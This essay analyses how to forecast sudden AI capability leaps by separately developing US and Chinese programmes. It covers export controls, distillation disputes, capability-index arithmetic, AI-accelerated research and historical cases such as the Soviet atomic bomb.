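# Sudden leaps by separate national AI programmes: how to forecast them and avoid being caught off guard

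## What counts as a leap, and who is surprised by it

In 2024, before releasing its first reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before answering), OpenAI told senior US officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, which stunned people in government and industry, according to The Washington Times (2025).

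OpenAI was about right on when a competitor would catch up, but wrong about which one. Katrina Mulligan, who works on the company's ties with military and intelligence officials, said OpenAI had not expected the first laboratory to repeat its breakthrough to be Chinese.

American and Chinese companies develop the world's most capable AI models, increasingly apart from each other. Each government therefore sees much of the other's progress late or in part, and some of it not at all. Now and then, one of them will discover a leap, meaning that the other's known capability has risen well above what observers expected from its earlier trend. Anyone who plans around the rivalry needs to estimate how likely a leap is within a given period and how large it would be. A leap can surprise either country, and everyone else too. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay critical of US chip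 policy, warns that closed development will leave even American allies less able to judge how far the leaders have come.

### How the two programmes came apart

Decoupling is the separation of two countries' AI development, so that chips, researchers, models and findings move less freely between them. The United States took the first big step in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China. It tightened the rules a year later, partly to stop Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, from selling China chips that fell just below the performance limits.

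US policy has gone back and forth since then, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* recounts. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a licence requirement for these chips worldwide. In May, days before the requirement was to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. In December 2025 President Trump let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the best one Washington had previously allowed. By the end of May 2026 his administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies.

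Until late 2026 Chinese companies could also use chips they could not import by renting them in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that this remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. In mid-November the US government issued a rule that requires foreign owners of Nvidia hardware to get an American licence before they lease significant computing power to Chinese firms. The rule exempts some commercial uses, and owners with existing Chinese customers have until February 2027 to comply.

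Beijing also restricts foreign AI chips. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report from November 2025, says that new data centres with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips. When Washington allowed exports of the H200, China's planning agency responded with a licensing regime that mirrors the American one and approves each purchase separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong awaiting shipment in November 2026, while several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. A count of US export licences is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese developers have in China. It overstates the legal supply and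 leaves out whatever they smuggle or rent.

Researchers also move less freely. In 2025 Chinese authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. In 2026 they began requiring some AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. It is unclear how many people the rule covers.

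Access to the models themselves has also narrowed. Most leading US models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the trained parameters and sells access. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed two of the strongest, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export control, and that Anthropic responded by shutting off access for everyone. A month later Trump was threatening to block American access to Chinese models, according to DW.

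### What still crosses the border

The separation is far from complete. Researchers on both sides still publish, and China leads the world in AI publications, according to Stanford University's AI Index (Caixin Global, 2026). People also carry knowledge between countries. The founder of the Beijing start-up Moonshot, for example, earned his doctorate in Pittsburgh (Newsday, 2026). Some chips reach China illegally. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, including servers full of Nvidia chips.

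Several Chinese companies also release their best models with open weights, which means anyone can download and run the trained parameters. A foreign government can test such a model as thoroughly as it likes without asking the developer. It can't test a closed model as thoroughly, and it can't test an unreleased one.

Distillation is the most disputed channel. A developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions, which spares it much of the research behind the stronger model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges with its model Claude. In April the White House accused China in a memo of copying on an industrial scale, according to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026). Beijing calls the claim "groundless",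 Broadband Breakfast reported, and Moonshot denies having done it.

Forecasters need to know whether a programme depends on distillation. If it does, it relies on what the leader has released, so it should stay some way behind and slow down if the leader closes access. A programme that does not need distillation could overtake the leader, and an observer who wrongly attributed its progress to copying would be unlikely to see this coming.

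Third countries can draw on the same traffic. The Tokyo company Sakana AI sells a system that passes each task to one of several publicly available models, and claims that the combination reaches the level of Mythos. This method does not require a large national programme.

### When a surprise is strategic

Many leaps would not prompt governments to act. To distinguish the serious cases, *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a white paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, defines a strategic technological surprise as a technological development that unexpectedly overturns core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and thereby requires a major response.

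Their test has four parts:

- **Who causes it.** A rival state that gains a power-altering capability can qualify even where the United States had the capability first.
- **Who is surprised.** It has to be a decision maker with responsibility for overall policy in the area. Astonished engineers or investors do not count.
- **How much it disrupts.** The effect must be deep and widespread within at least one domain.
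- **What response it forces.** The event must warrant a large shift of resources, a change in institutions or a reform of policy.

The first part implies that a rival need not take the lead; closing most of the gap can be enough. In 1957, the satellite Sputnik shocked Americans more because the Soviet Union had reached orbit first than because of the technical feat itself.

The fourth part makes the risk hard to quantify. Langan Riekhof and Lin concede that it leaves the label "somewhat discretionary", because policymakers' reactions help to determine whether a development was strategic. Their main example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which they call a strategic shock, yet they name no response to it on the scale of the research agency that the United States founded after Sputnik. Two forecasters could agree on everything that happened in January 2025 and still disagree about whether it counted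 as a strategic shock. It is safer to forecast the leap first, on a measured scale, and then ask separately whether a particular government would be surprised and would react.

### Three kinds of leap

A government that finds itself suddenly behind its expectations may be looking at any of three situations.

In a development leap, the rival's actual capability rises abruptly, for instance because its researchers find a much better training method. The rival may be nearly as surprised as everyone else.

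A disclosure leap surprises only outsiders, because the developer made steady progress in private and then revealed it all at once. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Axios that the Chinese may well have very good systems in private and that Americans would be arrogant to assume otherwise. He offered no evidence, and little would be available if the systems were secret. American companies could also produce a disclosure leap. Axios suggested that after the export control of June 2026, they may grow wary of showing their strongest models for fear of further intervention.

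Overlooked progress was public all along, but decision makers did not notice or believe it, sometimes even after a warning. Langan Riekhof and Lin list the usual reasons why warnings fail: they come too early, the event seems improbable, more urgent business is at hand, or the message does not suit the people who receive it.

An analyst could tell these apart using dated records. A jump in capability between successive internal versions of a model suggests a development leap, while steady improvement over the months before release suggests a disclosure leap. Overlooked progress can be identified without the rival's internal records, because papers, patents and earlier public models already show the trend.

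The same event can surprise some observers and not others. Langan Riekhof and Lin treat R1 as progress that Washington overlooked. They write that most AI researchers were not shocked, and that officials talked too rarely with the people who were following China's work. This is hard to reconcile with Mulligan's account, in which a Chinese laboratory surprised OpenAI's staff, who were as close to the research as anyone. Perhaps specialists knew how good DeepSeek was in general but not how quickly it had made its last step. Either way, the chance of a surprise depends on whose surprise is meant.

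### Compute, efficiency and a scale for capability

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Training requires the most advanced chips, but inference, which means running a finished model, can run on less advanced ones, and Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips for it. Tom's Hardware compares a cluster of 10,000 H200 chips to the clusters used for the generation of OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, and notes that US laboratories now run systems of more than 100,000 chips.

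Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given capability. A developer that halves the compute its method needs gains as much as if it had doubled its chips. Export controls restrict only the chips, and Langan Riekhof and Lin trace part of the American misjudgement of China to this limit. Chinese engineers who lacked the best hardware wrote software closely fitted to the hardware they had, an old technique that had fallen out of favour while computing power was cheap. Outside observers had assumed that the solution was always more advanced hardware. Efficiency is also harder to watch from abroad, because chips leave traces such as licences and shipments, whereas a better method may leave none until a model appears.

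Judging whether a rise is above the trend requires a scale for measuring capability. The most convenient is the Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines results on dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

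Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen roughly linearly, by 14 points a year. Among models without reasoning, it rose by 6 points a year. A forecast that extended the slower trend would have been 8 points too low after one year because the method changed. An earlier estimate, which started in April 2024, gave about 15 points a year, but both rates come to roughly 1.2 points a month.

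The rate turns a gap in points into a gap in time:

months ahead of trend = 12 × (observed score − expected score) ÷ 14

Suppose a programme's best model scores 140 and the programme keeps pace with the frontier. Its best model should score 147 six months later. If the programme shows a model that scores 155 at that point, the model is 8 points above the programme's trend, or about seven months early.

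However, a small rise above the trend is not good evidence of a leap. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and its o1 scored 142.7 that December, a rise of 6 points where the trend predicts a little under 4. But Epoch's 90% confidence interval for o1-mini alone runs from 133 to 138, so the extra 2 points could easily be noise.

Converting points into months is also imprecise over short periods. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points. At 14 points a year, that would be seven months, but Epoch AI measures the average lag at four. This is probably because the frontier advances in jumps, one release at a time, so a follower only a few months behind can still trail by the full gain from the latest release.

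A single score also averages very different skills. In April 2026 US government testers put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the leading American systems. Three months later Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to have closed much of that gap, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Within a week or so British and American testers reported that K3's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). A rival could as easily have an average overall score and be far ahead in the one field that a defence ministry cares about.

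## How separate development can produce leaps

Programmes that share papers, staff and chips learn from each other gradually, so none builds up much that would surprise the others. Separate programmes can build up a great deal, such as finished models, unfamiliar methods, chips or a faster way of doing research. Any of these can reach the outside world suddenly.

### Progress held back and shown at once

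A disclosure leap can be large even if progress is smooth. Suppose a developer's best model improves by a steady 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the frontier's recent pace. If the developer releases nothing for 12 months and then shows its newest model, outsiders see a jump of 15 points.

How far the jump surprises an observer depends on the pace they had assumed:

surprise in points = years of silence × (true yearly gain − assumed yearly gain)

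An observer who assumed 10 points a year would have an estimate 5 points too low. The rival actually gains 5 points every four months, so it is four months ahead of that estimate. The error grows as long as the silence lasts.

| Assumed gain per year | Error after 12 months of silence | Error after 24 months of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | none | none |
| 10 points | 5 points (4 months) | 10 points (8 months) |
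| 6 points, the rate for models without reasoning | 9 points (7 months) | 18 points (14 months) |
| 0 points | 15 points (12 months) | 30 points (24 months) |

The last row is worth taking seriously because anyone who ranks countries by their latest public models assumes that a developer that releases nothing has made no progress.

Developers decide when to disclose their progress. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said that companies share information about AI progress when it suits them. Toner leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. Developers also have a reason to hold back their best models, because rivals can't train on the outputs of a model they can't access. Epoch AI, in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), notes that leading laboratories could reserve their strongest models for themselves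 or selected customers.

However, a company that hides its best model for a year earns nothing from it in that time and loses customers to competitors. There is also no public sign that Chinese companies are holding back much stronger models. According to Epoch AI, the best Chinese models since 2023 have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, and never by less than four. If a Chinese company had secretly caught up, its model would have matched the leaders on release, and none has. That doesn't rule out a model that is still secret, and a state laboratory with no customers would feel less pressure to release one.

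Langan Riekhof and Lin think the mere emergence of a technology is less likely to surprise governments today, because information travels easily and so much innovation is open. Decoupling closes part of that open system, so their argument weakens as the two countries separate.

### Scarce chips and different methods

When export controls cut Chinese developers off from the best chips, they wrote software that made fuller use of the chips they had. After a few years of this, Chinese and American methods may differ widely, and neither side knows exactly how good the other's methods are.

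Two of DeepSeek's best-known inventions save compute or memory. Multi-head latent attention compresses the data a model stores about the text it has already processed, so the model needs less memory to run. Group relative policy optimisation reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. The usual approach trains a second model to estimate how well the first is doing. DeepSeek's version instead has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average.

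Scarcity may also encourage bolder research. Epoch AI suggests that leading laboratories tend to stick to proven methods because a radical idea that fails in a huge training run wastes a lot of money. A small developer loses much less when such an idea fails.

A more efficient training method produces a leap when the programme that developed it gets more chips. A programme that triples its efficiency while chips are scarce, and later obtains three times as many chips, can train as if it had nine times its original compute. Foreign analysts who counted only the chips would expect a threefold increase.

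Even so, Epoch AI doubts that developers with few chips innovate faster overall. Testing new methods takes a lot of compute, and laboratories spend more on experiments than on final training runs. Some methods, such as the Transformer design used in modern language models, also save more compute at larger scale. And OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, developed many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models.

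DeepSeek's R1 is the best counterexample, but a limited one. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used about a tenth as much training compute as OpenAI's o1, but calls its figure for o1 a "speculative guesstimate". DeepSeek was also reproducing something that OpenAI had already shown to be possible. Scarcity has so far led developers to follow others efficiently, but has not put any of them in the lead.

The effects may appear in areas that a capability index doesn't measure. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, industry constraints and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to pursue other kinds of progress. Lower prices are likely one of them. Several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, are Chinese, although Epoch AI warns that OpenRouter's users are not typical. A government that watches only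 the top test scores could miss a rival that has made adequate AI cheap enough to deploy widely.

### When methods cross the border

Methods are easy to transfer. Toner told the senators that an algorithmic secret may be only a few sentences long, or even one, and that researchers carry such secrets in their heads when they change employers. In 2023 an intruder broke into OpenAI's internal communication channels and stole information about how the company develops its technology.

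When programmes develop separately, they learn each other's improvements less often, but a programme gains more each time it does. Suppose two programmes have worked apart, and each has found improvements that triple its efficiency. If the improvements are unrelated, a programme that learns the other's can combine them with its own, going from three to nine times its original efficiency. If efficiency normally triples every year, that is a year's progress at once.

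More likely, the two will have discovered some of the same things. Efficiency gains multiply, so it makes sense to measure the overlap in logarithms. If half of each gain overlaps, the crossing adds only the square root of 3, or about 1.7x, which is six months' progress. In general:

months gained = 12 × (1 − overlap) × log(rival's gain) ÷ log 3

The longer two programmes develop separately, the more each can learn from the other. If each improves threefold a year, it will have improved ninefold after two years. Even if half of that progress overlaps, meaning a factor of 3 is common to both, each could still gain another factor of 3 from the other.

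These are months of progress in efficiency alone. The frontier also advances because developers add compute, so a year's worth of efficiency should raise a programme's index score by less than the 15 points the frontier gains in a year. Some methods won't transfer at all, since software tailored to one make of chip may save little on another. The recipient also has to work out which methods are worth using and then train a new model, and Epoch AI reckons the training alone might take three months. An analyst who learned of a leak in time would have at least those months of warning.

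Rivals have reproduced important results quickly, even from sparse information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has shown that something can be done, others commit the effort to do it. Export controls can't stop laboratories in other countries from learning that a result is possible.

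Chinese work reaches American developers too. According to Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to refine its own model, Inkling. When the two sides learn from each other, both may rise above their earlier trends while the gap between them stays about the same. A one-way leak is more likely to change the ranking.

### What distillation adds

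Distillation transfers a model's skills without revealing how its developer produced them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

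Later counts were much higher. Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges between April and June 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, an American think tank. SCSP cautions that these are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

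On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory with a more detailed accusation than the US government's April memo. Intelligence Community News summarises the advisory in *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop.

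They also disputed DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million, arguing that it left out the cost of distilled data. As The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out, they were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

China's Commerce Ministry again rejected the US claims, said distillation is a common practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures, according to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed Chinese progress to self-reliance.

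Some Chinese researchers, however, have described how they used US models to produce training material. Reuters found these accounts in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Much of that work aims at small, cheap models for industry, so it doesn't show how the most capable Chinese models were built.

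Researchers put Chinese AI three to six months behind the best American models. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times, which would mean distillation saves the follower roughly three to six months. This is the clearest estimate of the effect, but it is one expert's judgement rather than a measurement.

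Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Part of its evidence is Olmo 3, an openly documented American model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Olmo 3's developers also used other techniques, so sixfold is an upper limit for what distillation contributed.

Gains on single tests can be much larger. One small DeepSeek model rose from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from a stronger model. Such figures are weak evidence of a model's general ability.

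Measuring the effect of distillation cleanly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that outsiders can't do this because they have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than in abstract puzzles, but this may be because science and coding are easier to distil or because Chinese companies put their limited resources into skills that sell.

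CNAS, a Washington think tank that favours stronger countermeasures, argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would hardly go to such lengths if distillation didn't help. That is a fair reason to think it helps, but forecasters can't use it to estimate how much.

Experts disagree about whether distillation is becoming more or less useful. American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. Hindustan Times presents this as a growing opportunity for Chinese companies, which can use distillation to copy the results of that expensive training.

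Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, draws the opposite conclusion in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He says copied answers help mainly in an early stage of refining a model, and that the developer must still do a lot of reinforcement learning itself, so the copied answers matter less as this later training contributes more. He also thinks Fable 5 came too late to have affected Kimi K3. Toner, too, considers distillation unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, which is hard to reconcile with the agencies' use of the word "core".

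Recent American countermeasures may help to settle this. Anthropic says they have cut the amount of harvested data by 90–99%, though it does not promise that this will last. Chinese models trained after the cut should fall several months further behind if Khan is right, and less than that if Lambert is. The blog Interconnected expects a temporary setback that hurts independent Chinese laboratories more than large technology companies, which have plenty of their own data. The result will be hard to interpret at first, because Chinese developers can still use data they collected earlier and distil from each other's models.

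Distillation has a built-in limit as a source of leaps. Hindustan Times compares Chinese AI to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming has reportedly given a similar warning, according to Realtid's *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller*. Leaps from distillation are therefore likely to be catch-up jumps in the months after an American release.

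The copying also gives the leader some warning. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could see which skills MiniMax was trying to copy. If American companies shut distillers out, they will lose this information about their rivals' plans.

### A sudden gain in compute

Ideas alone rarely make up for a large shortage of chips. If efficiency triples each year, it takes about 25 months of gains to offset a tenfold deficit in compute. Some Chinese companies face a deficit of that size. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

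A deficit can shrink quickly, though, if a new supply of chips appears. Cutting a tenfold deficit to fivefold would help the follower as much as seven or eight months of better methods. Imports would be the quickest source, and Beijing could add greatly to the country's supply by approving the roughly 600,000 H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong. It could also pool chips now held by separate companies, which would allow a much larger training run without changing the national total that foreign analysts track.

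Domestic production could eventually supply more than either, but it faces a bottleneck in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Netherlands does not allow it to sell them to China. Chinese chipmakers instead use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which raises costs and produces more defective chips. Toner notes that stolen chip designs are of limited use without a leading-edge factory, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC runs most of those.

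In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine early that year. It could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The public thus learned of the prototype most of a year after its completion, so chipmaking can also produce disclosure leaps. Turning such a machine into better AI would still take years. Engineers have to make it reliable, a factory has to produce chips with few enough defects, and a developer has to install those chips in data centres, adapt its software and train a model. Factories and large data centres are hard to hide, so a leap that depends on Chinese chips should give more warning than one that depends on a new method, provided somebody is watching the factories.

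Epoch AI thinks the capability gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and because Chinese chip production is hard to expand quickly. It is less sure about the longer run, when China has a better chance of catching up in chipmaking. Meanwhile, American companies are building data centres that will each hold millions of chips. The next leap from added compute is therefore more likely to surprise Beijing than Washington.

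### AI that speeds up AI research

Laboratories use their own models to write code and help with experiments. If this makes research faster, the next model arrives sooner and can speed up the work further. A laboratory with more compute can run more copies of the best available model, so the leader's advantage could grow even if the ratio of chips between the two countries stayed the same.

Suppose AI doubled a programme's pace from 15 to 30 index points a year. After one month the programme would be 1.25 points above its old trend, too little for an outsider to notice. The gap would be 7.5 points after six months and 15 after a year. Only a sustained doubling would produce a clear leap. If the programme released nothing during that year, outsiders would learn of the whole gain at once.

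When the laboratories measured their own research in 2026, they found that AI was doing a growing share of the work, but they found no sustained doubling in the pace of research. Epoch AI similarly judged in April that the gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though it thought this would probably change within a few years.

AI can do a large share of research work while speeding up research only modestly. Suppose AI makes half of the work five times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The work then takes 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 of the original time, so research goes about 1.7 times as fast. Even if AI finished its half instantly, the pace would only double. Experiments are the most likely bottleneck, because a laboratory's chips limit how many it can run. Forecasters should therefore pay more attention to whether AI has begun to speed up the slowest steps than to how much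 code it writes.

The Chinese company MiniMax also says that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training, CNAS reports, but such a claim is little evidence of how much speed the company gained. Outsiders have few ways to check these claims because most of the evidence is in laboratories' internal records. Toner wants companies to disclose how far they have automated their research, so that a runaway feedback loop could not develop in secret.

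### Do leaking ideas keep rivals close?

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson doubted it. He thought progress comes from many small innovations that projects copy and trade, so even the leader depends on what others have found.

Yudkowsky replied that a self-improving AI might advance faster than ideas could leak. He also argued that what one system had learned might be of little use to one with a different design. Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, treated the dispute as a question of timing, arguing that a leader can pull ahead of its rivals if it completes its rapid growth before the runner-up begins.

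The development of language models has mostly supported Hanson's view so far. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a repeating cycle in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. By the firm's measurements, each generation of open models has taken half as long as the previous one to match the first closed model of its era.

But a rival that stays equally close in time can still fall further behind in capability. A follower that is always seven months behind trails by about 9 points when the frontier gains 15 points a year, and by 17.5 points when it gains 30. AI-driven research could therefore double the leader's advantage even if ideas leaked as fast as ever. Yudkowsky was worried about this kind of acceleration, so years of ordinary progress don't refute him.

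Decoupling also weakens Hanson's argument, because it makes ideas leak less easily. Researchers carry fewer methods abroad when their travel is restricted, and developers learn less from models they can't use.

### Does decoupling make leaps rarer?

Decoupling may mostly slow the country that is behind. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a home-grown part and a part that comes from the United States through channels such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. Complete separation would remove the second part, leaving China with fewer ways to catch up suddenly, let alone overtake. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap may already be widening.

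The index scores give this view mixed support. SCSP estimates from an Epoch AI chart that the gap between the best American and Chinese models was roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Most of the narrowing happened after the first export controls, so the controls did not prevent a rapid catch-up. But R1, the model that brought the gap down to 3 points, used an approach that OpenAI had introduced. It is better evidence that ideas cross borders than that separate development produces leaps. The later widening is consistent with a chip shortage, but two or three releases could also account for it.

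Decoupling can make a rival's progress more surprising even if it slows that progress. Suppose export controls cut a programme's pace from 15 to 12 points a year, and the programme stops releasing models. Foreign analysts who are confident that the controls work assume it gains only 6 points a year. After a year, the programme is 6 points above their estimate, which is six months of progress at its reduced pace. If it had kept releasing models, the analysts would have corrected their error much earlier.

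Slower progress in China does not hold back the United States, which has more compute, stronger models to use in research, and a growing reason to keep those models from foreign developers who would train their own on the outputs. On present evidence, decoupling makes China less likely to take the lead suddenly and more likely to misjudge how far ahead the United States has moved.

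## What earlier technology rivalries show

Governments have often underestimated or overestimated their rivals' technology. Historical cases give an idea of how large these errors get and what causes them. They are less useful for judging how often such errors happen, because people rarely write about rivalries in which the estimates were right.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. American intelligence analysts did not expect a Soviet bomb until the early 1950s, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

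The size of the error depends on which American date one uses. In *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a memorandum to President Truman dated 6 July 1948, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter wrote that he thought a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" by mid-1950 at the earliest, and that mid-1953 was the most probable date. The first Soviet test came 10 months before the earlier date and 46 months before the later one.

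Later accounts give other figures. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that the bomb came at least five years earlier than expected, but this memorandum, which they cite, supports a gap of less than four. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* puts the error at nearly three years. According to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, Hillenkoetter told Congress that he had been wrong by only a "few months". He could get near that figure only by counting from the earliest date. One senator called the error a "very bad mis-estimate".

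The estimates did not improve with time. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces them from 1946:

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a bomb | Likely date | Test came before the earliest date by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | 1950–1953 | 4 months |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | none given | 4 months |
| December 1947 | 1951 | 1953 or later | 16 months |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 | 10 months |
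| August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 | 10 months |

In December 1947, US analysts were "almost certain" that the Soviet Union could not build an atomic bomb before 1951. As they studied the question further, their estimates became more precise but less accurate. They issued the last estimate in the table five days before the first Soviet test, in August 1949.

The main cause was a mistake about uranium. The Soviet Union had little high-grade ore, and the United States and Britain had bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment. The analysts assumed these controls worked and estimated Soviet uranium reserves from prewar geological surveys, which did not show that the Soviets could use poorer ore from the Urals.

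The analysts also had good evidence that they were wrong. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. Such calcium could separate uranium metal from ore, and nobody had another use for so much of it. The shipments implied that the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But the analysts trusted their figure for the uranium reserves, so they concluded that a project of that size was impossible.

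Forecasters who infer Chinese capability from the number of advanced chips in China could make the same mistake.

The analysts' second mistake was to base their timetable on the American project. A follower can go faster because it already knows the technology works. The Soviets also had help from German scientists and from spies in the American project. According to Burr, the spies saved them a year or two. British intelligence shared the assumption about uranium but forecast January 1951, so its error was 16 months, compared with the CIA's 46.

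Missing evidence misled them too. In July 1949 Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, summarised the latest estimate for his superiors. American intelligence had proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which one type of reactor needs, but had not heard even a rumour that the Soviets had graphite pure enough for the other main type. Arneson noted that a graphite reactor could not be ruled out. The bomb that the Soviets tested the following month used plutonium from a graphite reactor.

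Finally, few people were working on the question. The CIA office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and Steury found that none was devoted to atomic energy.

The Soviet leaders were also surprised. They had wanted to keep the test secret and did not know that American aircraft were collecting air samples over the North Pacific. One of these planes picked up radioactive debris on 3 September, and Truman announced the test on 23 September.

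American intelligence then overestimated Soviet capability. In October 1949 the Air Force estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951.

### Work that stayed secret for years

A laboratory is easier to hide than a nuclear test. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, and soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise while developing such weapons on a huge scale.

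Outsiders had some warning of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The US government suspected a leak, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. By then it had been running for about 16 years and employed tens of thousands of people.

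In this case, American officials suspected that there was a programme, and their error was mainly about its size. They had no way to measure it, because a laboratory that makes weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect.

In the case of public-key cryptography, outsiders made no estimate at all. The technique lets two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key, and it now protects most internet traffic. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT developed RSA, a practical version, in 1977.

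James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA method in 1973. GCHQ was more than six years ahead of public researchers on the idea and more than three years ahead on the method. It disclosed this work in 1997.

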